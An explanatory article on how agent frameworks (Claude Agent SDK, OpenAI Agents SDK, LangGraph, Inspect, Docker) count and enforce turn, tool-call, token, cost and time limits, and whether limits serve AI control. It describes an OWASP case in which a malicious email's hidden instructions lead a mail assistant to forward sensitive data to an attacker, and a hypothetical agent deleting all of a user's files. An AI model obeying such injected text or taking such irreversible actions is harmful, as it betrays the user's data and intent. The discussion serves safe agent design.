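# Step, action and time limits on autonomous AI agents

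## What is a limit on an agent's run, and what might it be limiting?

In current software usage, an AI agent is a language model (a system such as Claude or GPT that produces text in response to text) that works through a task by using tools. The model requests an action, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message, then receives the result and continues from there, often for many rounds without a person intervening. The number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, so the software that runs agents usually lets an operator set a limit on rounds, minutes or dollars, at which the run stops whether or not the agent has finished. The usual reasons for setting a limit are practical. Whether it also makes an agent safer is harder to answer and depends on what the limit actually restricts.

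In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish workflows, which follow a path that a programmer coded beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. They recommend agents for open-ended problems, where nobody can say at the start how many steps the work will need. Agents are useful for these problems because their number of steps isn't fixed in advance, which is also why people want to limit them.

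### One short run

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a kit for building agents called the Agent SDK. Its documentation describes an example in which a programmer gives an agent the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts holds program code, and the tests are short programs that check whether the code works as it should. The model first requests a command that runs the tests, and three fail. It then requests the contents of the code and test files. Next it requests an edit to the code and a second run of the tests, and all three pass. Finally, it reports the fix in a sentence of plain text, and the run ends because that response contains no further request.

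In an agent loop, the model produces output, software carries out any actions the output requests, and the results go back to the model as input for its next output. A run is one execution of the loop, from the prompt to the final answer or a forced stop.

The model only emits text, including structured requests to do things such as edit a file, and a separate program called the harness carries out those requests. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka calls the harness a "software scaffold" that decides what text the model sees, runs the tools, tracks progress and determines what happens next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The harness also enforces limits using a count it keeps itself, so they do not depend on the model's cooperation.

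Each request to act is a tool call. A turn is one pass through the loop, meaning a single model response and the tool calls it contains. The bug fix takes four turns and five tool calls, with one call in the first turn, two in the second, two in the third and none in the last.

Sources define "turn" differently. *Setting Limits*, a guide to the evaluation software Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, defines a turn as a single model generation, which is nearly the same as the Agent SDK's meaning. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code uses the word much more broadly, for everything from the user's message until the model has finished responding, including any number of tool calls. By that definition, the whole bug fix is one turn. From here on, "turn" means one pass through the loop.

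If the job were larger than the one in the example, with failures across twenty files, the model could use a tool call to start a second agent, give it part of the work and wait for its report. This subagent works in its own context window (the text available to a model at any moment) and returns only a summary. The first agent's record shows one tool call, however many turns the subagent took. Anyone who counts actions has to decide whether to include the subagent's.

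### What the ceilings are and why operators set them

Without a limit, an agent's loop ends when the model produces a response with no tool call. Unless the agent has some check to run, such as a test suite, only the model's output determines when the job is over. A limit can stop the loop regardless of the model's output.

Operators can set that limit on any of five quantities. A turn limit caps passes through the loop. A tool-call limit caps individual requests to act, so a turn with two calls counts twice. A time limit caps minutes, a token limit caps the text the model processes (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a cost limit caps the money spent on those tokens. A job like the bug fix costs little. Sample output on the same Agent SDK page shows a total of about three cents for an agent that fixes failing tests.

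The exact limit can matter a good deal. With a limit of two turns, the example run stops before the edit and the programmer's file is still broken. With three, the agent edits the file and runs the tests a second time, but has no turn left for a closing message reporting the change. Four turns are enough for the whole run.

A limit of this kind is different from a permission, although a harness usually offers both. Permissions depend on the type of action, so an operator can allow an agent to read files but forbid it to run shell commands. A turn or tool-call limit applies regardless of the type of action, so reading a file and deleting it each use one tool call.

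The most common practical reason for a limit is that agents get stuck. According to UK AISI's guide, a model may keep attempting a task that it has no realistic prospect of completing. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns developers against letting agents reason without iteration limits, because the resulting runaway loops consume tokens and time without improving the output. A vague prompt can also keep an agent running, even when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, "Improve this codebase" gives the agent no natural place to stop, since there is always something left to improve.

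A turn limit can't stop a command that hangs. If a model requests a command that takes an extremely long time or never returns, the harness waits and no new turn begins, so only a time limit helps. In one of its examples, UK AISI allows fifteen minutes for each attempt at a problem and three minutes for each command, so that a single command cannot use up the whole attempt. Conversely, an agent stuck in a loop of quick commands can go through a great many turns before a generous time limit ends it. This is one reason the guide recommends combining limits.

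A limit may also be there to control spending. What the model has read and written tends to stay in its context window until the harness condenses the older parts, so a late turn usually involves more text than an early one. Anthropic calls a budget a good default for agents in production. Schluntz and Zhang add that autonomy brings the potential for compounding errors as well as higher costs. A mistake in one turn becomes part of the input to the next, so an agent that misreads the problem early may build on that misreading for the rest of the run.

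People who test models also use limits to make results comparable. In Inspect, a limit on a task applies equally to every sample, or test problem, in the set. If researchers allowed one model fifty turns and another five hundred, they could not tell whether a gap in scores came from the models or from the limits. Even equal turn limits do not quite guarantee equal conditions, since one model may do far more reasoning in a single response than another.

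### What a limit might restrain

Schluntz and Zhang give a different reason. They write that it is common to include stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of iterations, "to maintain control", but they do not say control over what. A limit might restrain how hard the agent optimizes, meaning how forcefully it pushes the world toward its goal. It might restrain how much the agent changes the world along the way. Or it might restrain only what the run costs, in which case an operator who lowers the limit for safety saves money and gets a less finished task, but the run is no safer.

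Optimization pressure, or how hard a process optimizes, is how strongly the process steers toward outcomes that rank high on some goal and would be unlikely without it. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a common starting point for this definition. It ranks all possible outcomes by how well they serve the goal, then considers what share of them is at least as good as the actual outcome. A large share is little sign of steering, because chance could easily have done as well, but if the share is one in a trillion, something was almost certainly steering. Yudkowsky, who converts the share into bits, gives the example that a person would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

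One reader of the post reserves "pressure" for the effort that goes into a search and "power" for the result, whereas the definition just given concerns the result. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead defines optimization by a system's tendency to reach its target even when disturbed on the way.

A turn limit might reduce optimization pressure by restricting how many times an agent can try again, but it does nothing about a model comparing many plans within a single response, before it has acted. In the loop, an agent learns that its first attempt failed and can make another. Had the tests in the example still failed after the edit, the model could have kept editing the file until they passed. A low limit takes those later tries away. This matters for safety because an agent may pursue the wrong goal, through misalignment or a misunderstanding of the request, and the more strongly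 it steers toward a wrong goal, the worse the result is likely to be.

A run's footprint is the sum of the changes it makes outside the agent, weighted by how large they are and how hard they are to undo. In the bug fix, the footprint is one edited file, plus whatever the tests leave behind. The edit adds little because Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it and can restore the old version. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, these snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases and live deployments. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of tool calls whose side effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. A single irreversible action, meaning one whose effect nobody can undo, can add more to the footprint than many careful edits.

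A limit on actions plausibly restrains an agent's footprint when harm builds up over many similar actions. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, describes such a case. An assistant with access to a user's mailbox receives a malicious email, and hidden instructions in it trick the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. A cap on the rate at which the assistant can send mail would reduce the damage and give whoever is monitoring more time to notice. But OWASP lists rate limits among the measures that do not prevent the problem. It prefers to give the assistant no means of sending mail, or to have a person approve each message. This cap is also narrower than a turn limit, since it applies to one dangerous tool and doesn't restrict the agent's other work.

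An AI can apply very little optimization pressure and still have a huge footprint. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a structure around a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone. By Yudkowsky's measure, the AI has achieved almost nothing, because a coin fails to land heads about half the time anyway.

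OpenAI illustrates misunderstanding with an everyday example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Suppose two agents get this request for a desktop of four hundred files. The first opens the files in turn, works out which belong together, compares several folder schemes and writes out a proposed arrangement for the user to approve. Very few of the possible arrangements would suit the user as well, so this agent has optimized hard, but it has changed nothing on the computer. The second deletes everything with a single command. It has hardly optimized at all, because the user wanted the files in order and almost any outcome would have been at least as good. (The measure depends on the goal, and the same command would be a perfect hit if the goal were an empty desktop.) Its footprint is four hundred files, which are gone for good unless there is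 a backup. If both agents have a limit of ten turns and the first opens one file per turn, it stops with three hundred and ninety still unread. The second finishes in two turns, one to delete the files and one to report that the desktop is clean.

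## What do the limits in current agent software count, and what happens when one is reached?

Anthropic's Agent SDK counts each model response as a turn, so the agent that left 390 files unread after ten turns had used ten model responses. The same number set as a limit in another product may apply to something else. The small run that repaired auth.ts takes four turns and five tool calls. Inspect can also limit messages, which include the user's prompt, every model response and every tool result, and the run takes ten of those. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, counts the steps of its own scheduler, and the run takes about eight. A limit of six would let the agent finish if it applied to turns or tool calls, but would cut it off if it applied to messages or scheduler steps.

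### The limits side by side

The Claude Agent SDK runs the same loop as the coding agent Claude Code, so its rules describe both. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to the OpenAI Agents SDK, describes the same kind of loop, with a maximum number of turns that the programmer chooses. The guide also uses "turn" in its broader sense, calling a whole run "a single logical turn" in a chat.

LangChain's LangGraph runs an agent as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code. One node might call the model and another might run the tools. The LangChain library is built on LangGraph and provides ready-made agents, to which a programmer can add separate limits on model calls and tool calls.

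The table gives a month with each default, because defaults change between versions and old pages stay online.

| Limit | Unit | Default | Scope | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK and Claude Code, turns | Turns | None (November 2026) | The work on one message | The run ends with an error result; the operator can resume the session |
| Claude Agent SDK and Claude Code, budget | Dollars, including subagents | None (November 2026) | The conversation, until someone clears it | The run ends with an error result; background subagents stop |
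| OpenAI Agents SDK, turns | Turns | The guide gives none (February 2026) | One run | The software raises an error or returns a text the programmer prepared |
| LangGraph, recursion limit | Scheduler steps | 25 (JavaScript, November 2026) | One run | The software raises an error; saved state survives |
| LangChain, model calls | Model calls | None (November 2026) | One run or a whole thread | The run ends with an inserted message, or with an error |
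| LangChain, tool calls | Tool calls, to all tools or one | None (November 2026) | One run or a whole thread | The software refuses the excess calls and the run continues, unless the programmer chooses otherwise |
| Inspect | Turns, messages, tokens or dollars | The guide gives none (November 2026) | One test problem, a block of code or one agent | The attempt ends early and still receives a score |

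LangGraph's row is the only one that gives a number for the default. LangChain documents the JavaScript default as 25 scheduler steps. The evidence for Python is less direct. LangChain's *recursion_limit* entry gave 25 in August 2026, but it describes a setting in LangChain's core library, which LangGraph could override. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* entry, from July 2026, calls 25 "the LangGraph default ceiling". A reply in the forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)* quotes a line of LangGraph's source code that uses 25 when an environment variable is unset. These sources agree, but an operator who depends on the number should check it in the installed version.

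The limit set in an operator's code may also differ from the one the software enforces. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports that a limit of 100 worked on a local machine, but the same program still stopped at 25 on LangChain's hosting service. Changing the environment variable didn't help either. This is one user's account, but operators can easily test for the problem by running an agent designed to loop forever and seeing where it stops.

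### Seventeen model calls and sixty tool calls under a limit of fifty

nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, describes a run that seems to break LangGraph's rule. The agent had four tools and a recursion limit of 50. It made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls, 77 events in all, and finished normally. The tool calls alone came to more than fifty.

LangGraph runs a graph in rounds, which LangChain calls supersteps. In each round, it runs every node that is ready in parallel, and it starts the next round when all of them have finished. According to LangChain's *How to control graph recursion limit*, the limit is the number of supersteps a graph may execute before an error. In a forum reply to nirgi, pawel-twardziak traced through the source code how a ready-made agent uses supersteps. Each model call takes one superstep, and so does each round of tool calls, whether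 the model asked for one call or ten.

So the 60 tool calls cost nirgi's agent only about 16 supersteps, one for each gap between two model calls. In the simplest kind of agent, N model calls take

1 + N + (N − 1) = 2N

supersteps: one to start, one per model call, and one per round of tools in between. Seventeen model calls take 34, well under 50. A limit of 50 permits 25 model calls, and the default of 25 permits 12. The number of tool calls appears nowhere in the formula. nirgi's agent averaged 3.75 calls a round, but it could have made forty a round and still have used 34 supersteps.

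Code that a programmer adds around the model, which LangChain calls middleware, can also use up supersteps. For example, middleware might shorten the conversation before each model call. If it runs as its own node, each pass through the loop takes three supersteps instead of two, so a limit of 50 permits 16 model calls instead of 25. Middleware that only wraps the existing model or tool node adds no supersteps.

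pawel-twardziak describes nirgi's agent as having one such node before each model call and another at the start of the run. For 17 model calls, the formula then gives 3 × 17 + 1 = 52 supersteps, and the run should have failed. Either the description of the agent is wrong or the formula is off by a step or two, which isn't surprising for one person's reading of source code. The explanation of the 60 tool calls is more reliable because it depends only on the superstep rule, which LangChain itself documents.

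pawel-twardziak's advice follows from this. The programmer should put the real limits on model calls and tool calls, in numbers that suit the product, and should set the recursion limit several times higher than any sensible run needs, purely to catch endless loops. The example settings are 15 model calls, 60 tool calls and a recursion limit of 200. LangChain's own error page is consistent with this. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an accidental cycle, in which one node leads to a second and the second leads back, as the usual reason for hitting the limit, but adds that complex graphs may reach the default without any fault.

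### What a turn costs late in a run

Late turns cost more than early ones, because on every turn the harness sends the model the whole context again. If the context starts at c tokens and grows by g tokens a turn, then turn k reads c + g(k − 1) tokens, and a run of n turns reads

nc + gn(n − 1)/2

input tokens in total. The first term is the opening text, read n times. The second is the growth, which the model reads zero times on the first turn, once on the second, and so on up to n − 1.

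Suppose the context starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, each turn adds 2,000 tokens of output and tool results, and the model rereads the whole context every turn. Over 50 turns it reads 2.95 million tokens, of which 0.5 million are the opening text and 2.45 million are text added by earlier turns. Over 100 turns it reads 10.9 million, 3.7 times as many, with almost three quarters of them in the second 50 turns.

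Prompt caching reduces the price of this repetition. The company that serves the model stores the results of processing a request's opening text and charges less when a later request opens with the same text. An example price file in UK AISI's guide lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2.00 per million fresh input tokens, $2.50 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.10 per million read from it. In the best case, every turn reads all the earlier text from the cache and writes only the 2,000 new tokens. At those prices, the input costs are as follows.

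| Turns | Input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with full caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | $5.90 | $0.55 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $21.80 | $1.59 |

Caching divides the cost by more than ten, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns because cache reads aren't free. The second fifty turns cost almost twice as much as the first fifty. Output also becomes a large part of the total. At 500 tokens per response and the listed $10 per million, fifty responses add $0.25, nearly half of what the cached input costs.

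Long runs rarely follow the formula to the end. On the hundredth turn the example context holds 208,000 tokens, and a harness may have condensed it before then. Anthropic's harness does this automatically when the context window is nearly full, replacing older exchanges with a summary. If condensing brought the context back to 10,000 tokens after turn 50, the model would read 5.9 million tokens over a hundred turns instead of 10.9 million, not counting the tokens used to produce the summary. The summary may omit details from early in the run, including instructions in the original prompt, so Anthropic advises programmers to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the software adds to every request.

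Caching also makes a token limit work differently from a cost limit. UK AISI's token limit counts cached tokens like any others, so caching makes a run cheaper but doesn't let it go further. The operator can choose how to count tokens, though, and this greatly affects how long a run lasts. In the example run, with 500 tokens of output per response, a limit of 500,000 on all tokens runs out on turn 19. If the operator counts a tenth of the input plus all the output, which UK AISI offers as a way to allow for cheap input, the same limit lasts until turn 65. If only output counts, it lasts for 1,000 turns. An output limit comes closest to measuring how much the model thinks, since output includes the reasoning it writes before it answers.

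A cost limit behaves the opposite way, because it depends on price. UK AISI's sample cost limit is two dollars. Counting input alone, the example run reaches that limit on turn 28 without caching and on turn 116 with it. If an operator had chosen two dollars to approximate a turn limit, switching caching on would let agents run for about four times as many turns.

### When the software checks, and why spending overshoots

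A harness can count a model call before making it, but it can't know the call's cost in advance, because the price depends on the length of the response. Anthropic's software therefore compares spending with the budget after each response arrives, so a response that exceeds the budget still completes, and its cost still counts. In the example run without caching, the input has cost $1.94 after 27 turns, so a $2 budget allows another turn, and the run ends at $2.07.

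The possible overshoot grows as the run goes on. Input costs two cents on the first turn and 42 cents on the hundredth, before any output. Anthropic advises operators to leave headroom for one response, plus whatever running subagents spend before they stop.

Limits on counts are easier to enforce exactly. LangChain checks its model-call limit before each call, as pawel-twardziak explains, so the call that would exceed it never happens. For tool calls, the harness has the model's whole list of requests before running any of them. If the model asks for six calls and the limit allows only two more, LangChain can run two and return an error message for the rest.

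Inspect checks token and cost limits each time the evaluation calls a model, and a turn limit each time it records a turn. Once a conversation reaches the message limit, Inspect does not make another model call, because the call would be wasted. While messages are being added, however, it stops the attempt only if the total exceeds the limit. Inspect measures time with two clocks, one of which leaves out time the agent spends waiting.

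Some model calls don't count toward the limits. An evaluation may use a second model to approve the agent's tool calls or watch for misbehavior, and Inspect excludes that model's calls from the turn, token and cost limits when they run in the same process. Inspect still includes these calls in the reported cost, so a test problem with a two-dollar limit can show a total above two dollars even though the agent stayed within its limit. Retries don't count as extra turns either, so a request that fails twice and succeeds on the third try counts as one turn. Inspect raises an error if a researcher sets a cost limit for a model with no price data, because it can't enforce the limit.

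### Subagents and restarts

In the Claude Agent SDK, spending by subagents counts toward the budget. Once spending reaches the cap, any attempt to start another subagent fails, and the software stops those still running in the background. This enforcement requires Claude Code version 2.1.217 or later, so the cap may be weaker on older versions. Anthropic documents no such rule for turns, so the budget is the safer choice for limiting an agent and all its subagents. The token usage reported at the end of a run covers only the main agent, and the operator has to read a separate figure to see what the subagents used.

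In OpenAI's kit, an agent can hand the conversation over to another agent, such as a refund specialist. The software continues the same loop with the new agent, so both agents' turns count toward the same limit. OpenAI's guide has no equivalent rule for an agent that another agent uses as a tool.

Inspect has the most explicit arrangement. Its limits nest, and a model call counts toward every limit open around it. In UK AISI's example, an agent has a limit of 500,000 tokens and part of its work has a limit of 200,000, and tokens used in that part count toward both. If a subagent running as a tool hits its own limit, the main agent receives a message saying so and can carry on, perhaps by doing the work itself. Message limits are an exception, because only the innermost one applies. Code inside the agent can therefore lift the outer message limit for a while by opening a larger one inside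 it, but this doesn't work for token limits.

The effect of a limit also depends on when its counter resets. LangChain's *toolCallLimitMiddleware* has a run limit, which counts tool calls since the last human message, and a thread limit, which counts every tool call in the conversation's history. Both kinds of limit can apply at once. An example for LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* allows ten model calls per thread and five per run, so if a user's first two messages each use five calls, a third message would get none.

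In the Claude Agent SDK, the turn count restarts each time the software takes up a queued message, so with a limit of 50 turns, a user who queues five messages could get as many as 250 turns of work. Spending carries over from message to message, and once it reaches the budget, later messages in the conversation end immediately with the same error. A user can reset the budget with a command that clears the conversation.

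Limiting each run but not the whole conversation is harmless when a person reads the results and decides whether to write again. But if a script replies "continue" every time the agent stops, the agent gets a fresh allowance with each reply, and the per-run limit does not cap the total.

### What is left when the run stops

An agent that reaches its limit may have done nearly all of its work or nearly none. Products differ in what they then return to the operator.

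When a limit is reached, the Claude Agent SDK returns a result marked as an error, with no final text. The result includes the cost, the number of turns and a session identifier, which the operator can use to resume the session under a higher limit. The resumed agent keeps its earlier context, including the files it read and the actions it took. In a single run, the SDK also deliberately raises an error after returning the result, so a script that doesn't handle the error will crash. In a continuing conversation, the session stays open for the next message.

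When a run reaches its turn limit, OpenAI's kit raises an error unless the programmer has supplied a handler, which returns a text in place of the answer. In OpenAI's example, a run with a limit of three turns ends with "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." A user would probably take this for the agent's own account, but the programmer wrote it before the run began, and it contains no information about what the agent did. By default, LangChain similarly inserts an artificial AI message stating that the run exceeded its model-call limit.

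LangChain's tool-call limit differs from other limits because it doesn't stop the run by default. The default, one of three behaviors LangChain lists, blocks the excess calls with error messages and lets the model decide when to end. Ideally, the model will then write up what it has. If it keeps requesting tools, it will keep getting errors, and each response will add to the bill until a different limit ends the run. A programmer can instead have the limit stop the run at once. The software then also skips any other calls pending in the same response, so an agent that requests four calls with two left in its allowance gets none of them.

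With LangGraph, the operator can lose everything the agent had worked out, which worried nirgi. When a run reaches the recursion limit, an error replaces the result, so the program that started the run receives no partial answer. To prevent this loss, the program can collect the agent's state after every superstep and keep the latest copy. It can also save checkpoints, so that the operator can continue from the last one with a limit of, say, 200. An agent can avoid the error altogether by finishing early and returning what it has. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps that the graph can check for this purpose. Since version 1.2.0, of May 2026, the Python version of LangGraph has also offered a way to end a run from outside. According to LangChain's *Changelog*, this method lets the current superstep finish and saves a checkpoint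 from which the run can resume.

Inspect treats a limit as an early exit, not an error. It scores whatever output exists, nearly always as incorrect, according to UK AISI. This suits a test, where an unfinished solution should count as a failure, but models that were making no progress and models that needed one more turn may both score zero. The researcher can tell them apart from the log, which records how many turns each attempt took.

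These endings all concern the agent's record of its work and do not undo changes it has already made to files or databases. Stopping partway through such changes can itself cause harm.

### What a limit of fifty permits

A hypothetical agent never finishes on its own and makes four tool calls per turn, close to the rate in nirgi's run. Its context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per turn, as before. The operator sets a limit of 50 and changes nothing else.

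| Limit of 50 on | Model responses | Tool calls carried out | Input tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns (Claude Agent SDK) | 50 | 200 | 2.95 million |
| Supersteps (LangGraph, no middleware) | 25 | 96 | 850,000 |
| Tool calls (LangChain, set to stop at once) | 13 | 48 | 286,000 |
| Messages (Inspect) | 10 | 40 | 190,000 |

The longest of these runs makes five times as many tool calls as the shortest and reads more than fifteen times as many tokens. The order of the table would change for an agent that made one tool call per turn. A limit of 50 tool calls would then permit 51 responses, more than any other limit in the table, and the superstep limit would still permit 25.

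UK AISI's guide unintentionally illustrates the same thing. It demonstrates each limit on the same security exercise, with sample values of 30 messages, 300 turns, 500,000 tokens and two dollars. For the agent in the table, the message limit would end the attempt on turn 6, the turn limit on turn 300, the token limit on turn 19 and the cost limit, without caching, on about turn 28. The values are only meant to show the syntax, and UK AISI doesn't present them as equivalent, but a researcher who copied one into an evaluation could give the agent as few as 6 turns or as many as 300, depending on which one.

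## What does a time limit bound, and how long do agents run?

A limit of fifty turns caps the number of model responses, but the number that fit within a one-hour limit depends on conditions such as how long each response and tool call takes. If an agent takes ten seconds to produce each response and one second to run the tool call in it, it completes about 330 turns in an hour. Each of the other rows in the table changes one condition and keeps the rest.

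| Condition | Turns in one hour |
|---|---|
| Ten seconds per response, one second per tool call | About 330 |
| Responses 2.5 times as fast | 720 |
| A third of the hour spent waiting for a busy model service | About 220 |
| A five-minute test suite on every fifth turn | About 50 |
| Four agents working in parallel | About 1,300 |

The factor of 2.5 comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and refers to Fast Mode, a quicker way of serving the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Speed also varies without a faster mode. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues analyzed logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. A quarter of Codex's responses came at 19 tokens per second or slower, and a tenth at 55 or faster. Long contexts slowed Codex down, from about 43 tokens per second at the start of a typical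 session to about 29 when the context neared 185,000 tokens, so late turns take longer and cost more. Context length explained only part of the spread, and the researchers suspect that scheduling and the state of the provider's servers account for some of the rest.

The time commands take varies far more than the time models take. In the same logs, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds and 90% finished within 14 seconds, but the 4% that lasted more than a minute accounted for 85% of total tool time. How much an agent does in an hour therefore depends largely on whether it needs one of the few slow commands.

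Parallel agents have the opposite effect, because they fit several hours of work into one hour of clock time. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous agent work as an agent workday. According to a Russian news report on its figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents went from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours of work in a 24-hour day, which requires several agents running at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four.

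### Clock time and working time

Inspect has separate limits for clock time, which is the time since the attempt began, and working time, which leaves out waiting. An attempt is waiting while it queues for a connection to the model, while Inspect retries a failed request, while a person or a second model reviews a tool call, or while it needs a person to answer a question. With only a clock limit, a model tested while its provider was overloaded would get fewer turns than one tested on a quiet day, and might score lower as a result.

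If an attempt has several tasks under way at once, Inspect counts it as working whenever any of them is running a model request or a command, even if the others are waiting. Overlapping waits count once, so working time cannot exceed clock time. Four subagents that work side by side for an hour use at most one hour of the limit.

Working time can also come out too low. If an agent starts a long computation in the background of its sandbox, the isolated environment where its commands run, it may then request a tool call that a person takes twenty minutes to approve. The computation continues, but Inspect doesn't count those twenty minutes because it treats the attempt as waiting. Inspect also doesn't count the time taken by commands that an agent inside the sandbox runs on its own. UK AISI warns that an attempt can run much longer than its working limit, and advises researchers always to set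 a clock limit as well. Its example sets a working limit of ten minutes and a clock limit of thirty.

Errors in the other direction are smaller. For some model providers, Inspect cannot separate a successful request from the retries before it, so it counts the retries as work.

Inspect also enforces the two limits differently. When clock time runs out, it cancels the code the next time the code pauses for a result. It checks working time only periodically, for example when the agent calls a model. An operator who needs a run to end by a certain time needs the clock limit, because a background process can keep changing files while working time isn't being counted.

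The agent software from Docker, a company best known for software that packages programs in isolated containers, measures time in a third way. The time limit in its *Budget* applies to the sum of the agents' turn durations over a whole session, so time between the user's messages does not count. Docker chose this because a limit on clock time could expire during a coffee break. Under such a limit, if a user set two minutes and then left the session open for ten, the next message would trip the limit although the agent had done nothing in the meantime.

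In the Washington logs, the average session stayed open for 8.2 hours, but the models and their tools were busy for about 40 minutes of that. For almost all the rest, the person was reading, thinking, typing or away.

Because Docker adds durations together and all subagents share one allowance, four agents working in parallel for fifteen minutes should use up an hour. Docker's limit therefore measures the agents' combined working time, whereas Inspect's two limits measure elapsed time, one including waits and the other excluding them. Docker checks its limit only between turns and never interrupts a model call or tool that has already started. Like a turn limit, it can't stop a hanging command, so the operator still needs a timeout on each command.

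### How long runs last

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, stops to ask the user a question, or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this period a turn, in the broad sense defined in its glossary, but "stretch" is less confusing here.

The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, changed much more, rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two causes for the decline: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work.

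Anthropic calls the length of an agent's run an imperfect proxy for its autonomy, meaning how far it operates without human direction. A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and subagents can shorten a run by working in parallel, but neither makes the agent less independent. Runs get longer when users attempt more ambitious tasks. The user base was also growing quickly, and Anthropic's study could observe only the net effect of all these changes.

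Anthropic nevertheless takes the rise as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them, because the rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. The smoothness does make model releases unlikely to be the only cause. But Anthropic attributes the later decline partly to a change in who was using the product, which suggests that the tail is sensitive to the mix of users. A changing mix could have produced part of the rise too.

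People also limit how long agents run by interrupting them. When Anthropic had Claude sort half a million human interruptions by reason, 17% were attributed to Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much.

The Washington logs record what happens within a stretch. Zhu and colleagues use "request" to mean one user message and everything the agent does in response.

| Per request | Average | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
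|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 10.8 | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Time | 4.3 minutes | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 43.9 minutes |

The average request also took 8.8 model calls. The medians are far below the averages because a few very long requests pull the averages up. The median time is close to Anthropic's, but long requests are much more common. About one request in a hundred passed 44 minutes in these logs, compared with roughly one stretch in a thousand in Anthropic's data at its peak. The 43 developers were logging their own research work, so they probably used agents more heavily than the average customer. Some of the difference may also come from how time was measured. Claude Code's logs record only when a tool call started and returned, so the duration can include minutes a person spent deciding whether to approve a command.

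A limit of 45 minutes per request would have stopped just under 1% of these requests. Those would mostly have been waiting for a slow command. At the 99th percentile, tools took 34.4 minutes of a request's time and the model's output took 13.6. A time limit meant to restrict how much an agent does will often stop one that has done rather little.

How much an agent does between messages also depends on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds an average of around ten actions per prompt, with some prompts leading to over a hundred. Sessions had about five actions per prompt when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about twelve when the user seemed to be an expert. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, there were about sixteen actions per prompt.

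Both of Anthropic's studies leave out Claude Code sessions that run without a person interacting, which the second describes as a substantial share of activity. These sessions probably include the longest runs. Anthropic's February study mentions systems of several agents that operate autonomously for hours, and its figures for stretches in interactive sessions are not an upper limit on how long agents run elsewhere.

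### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes "time horizons" for AI models, which measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given reliability. The usual reliability is 50%, so METR expects a model with a twelve-hour horizon to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert twelve hours.

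METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any reliability p:

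t = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR (2026) uses this form in a note on its modeling assumptions. For a model with an h of twelve hours, and taking β as 1 for illustration, the 80% horizon is three hours. The formula does not include the time the agent took.

In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) likewise explains that the horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, and that agents that solve a task are usually much faster than people. A twelve-hour time limit for a model with a twelve-hour horizon would therefore probably be far too loose. Anthropic compared METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile stretch in Claude Code, about 42 minutes. The figures are compatible because the first is a person's time on a test task and the second is an agent's time in ordinary use.

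The horizons are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test set had few very long tasks, and that their human completion times were more often guessed than measured. The horizons also apply only to the kind of work tested, which is mostly software and research. On tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

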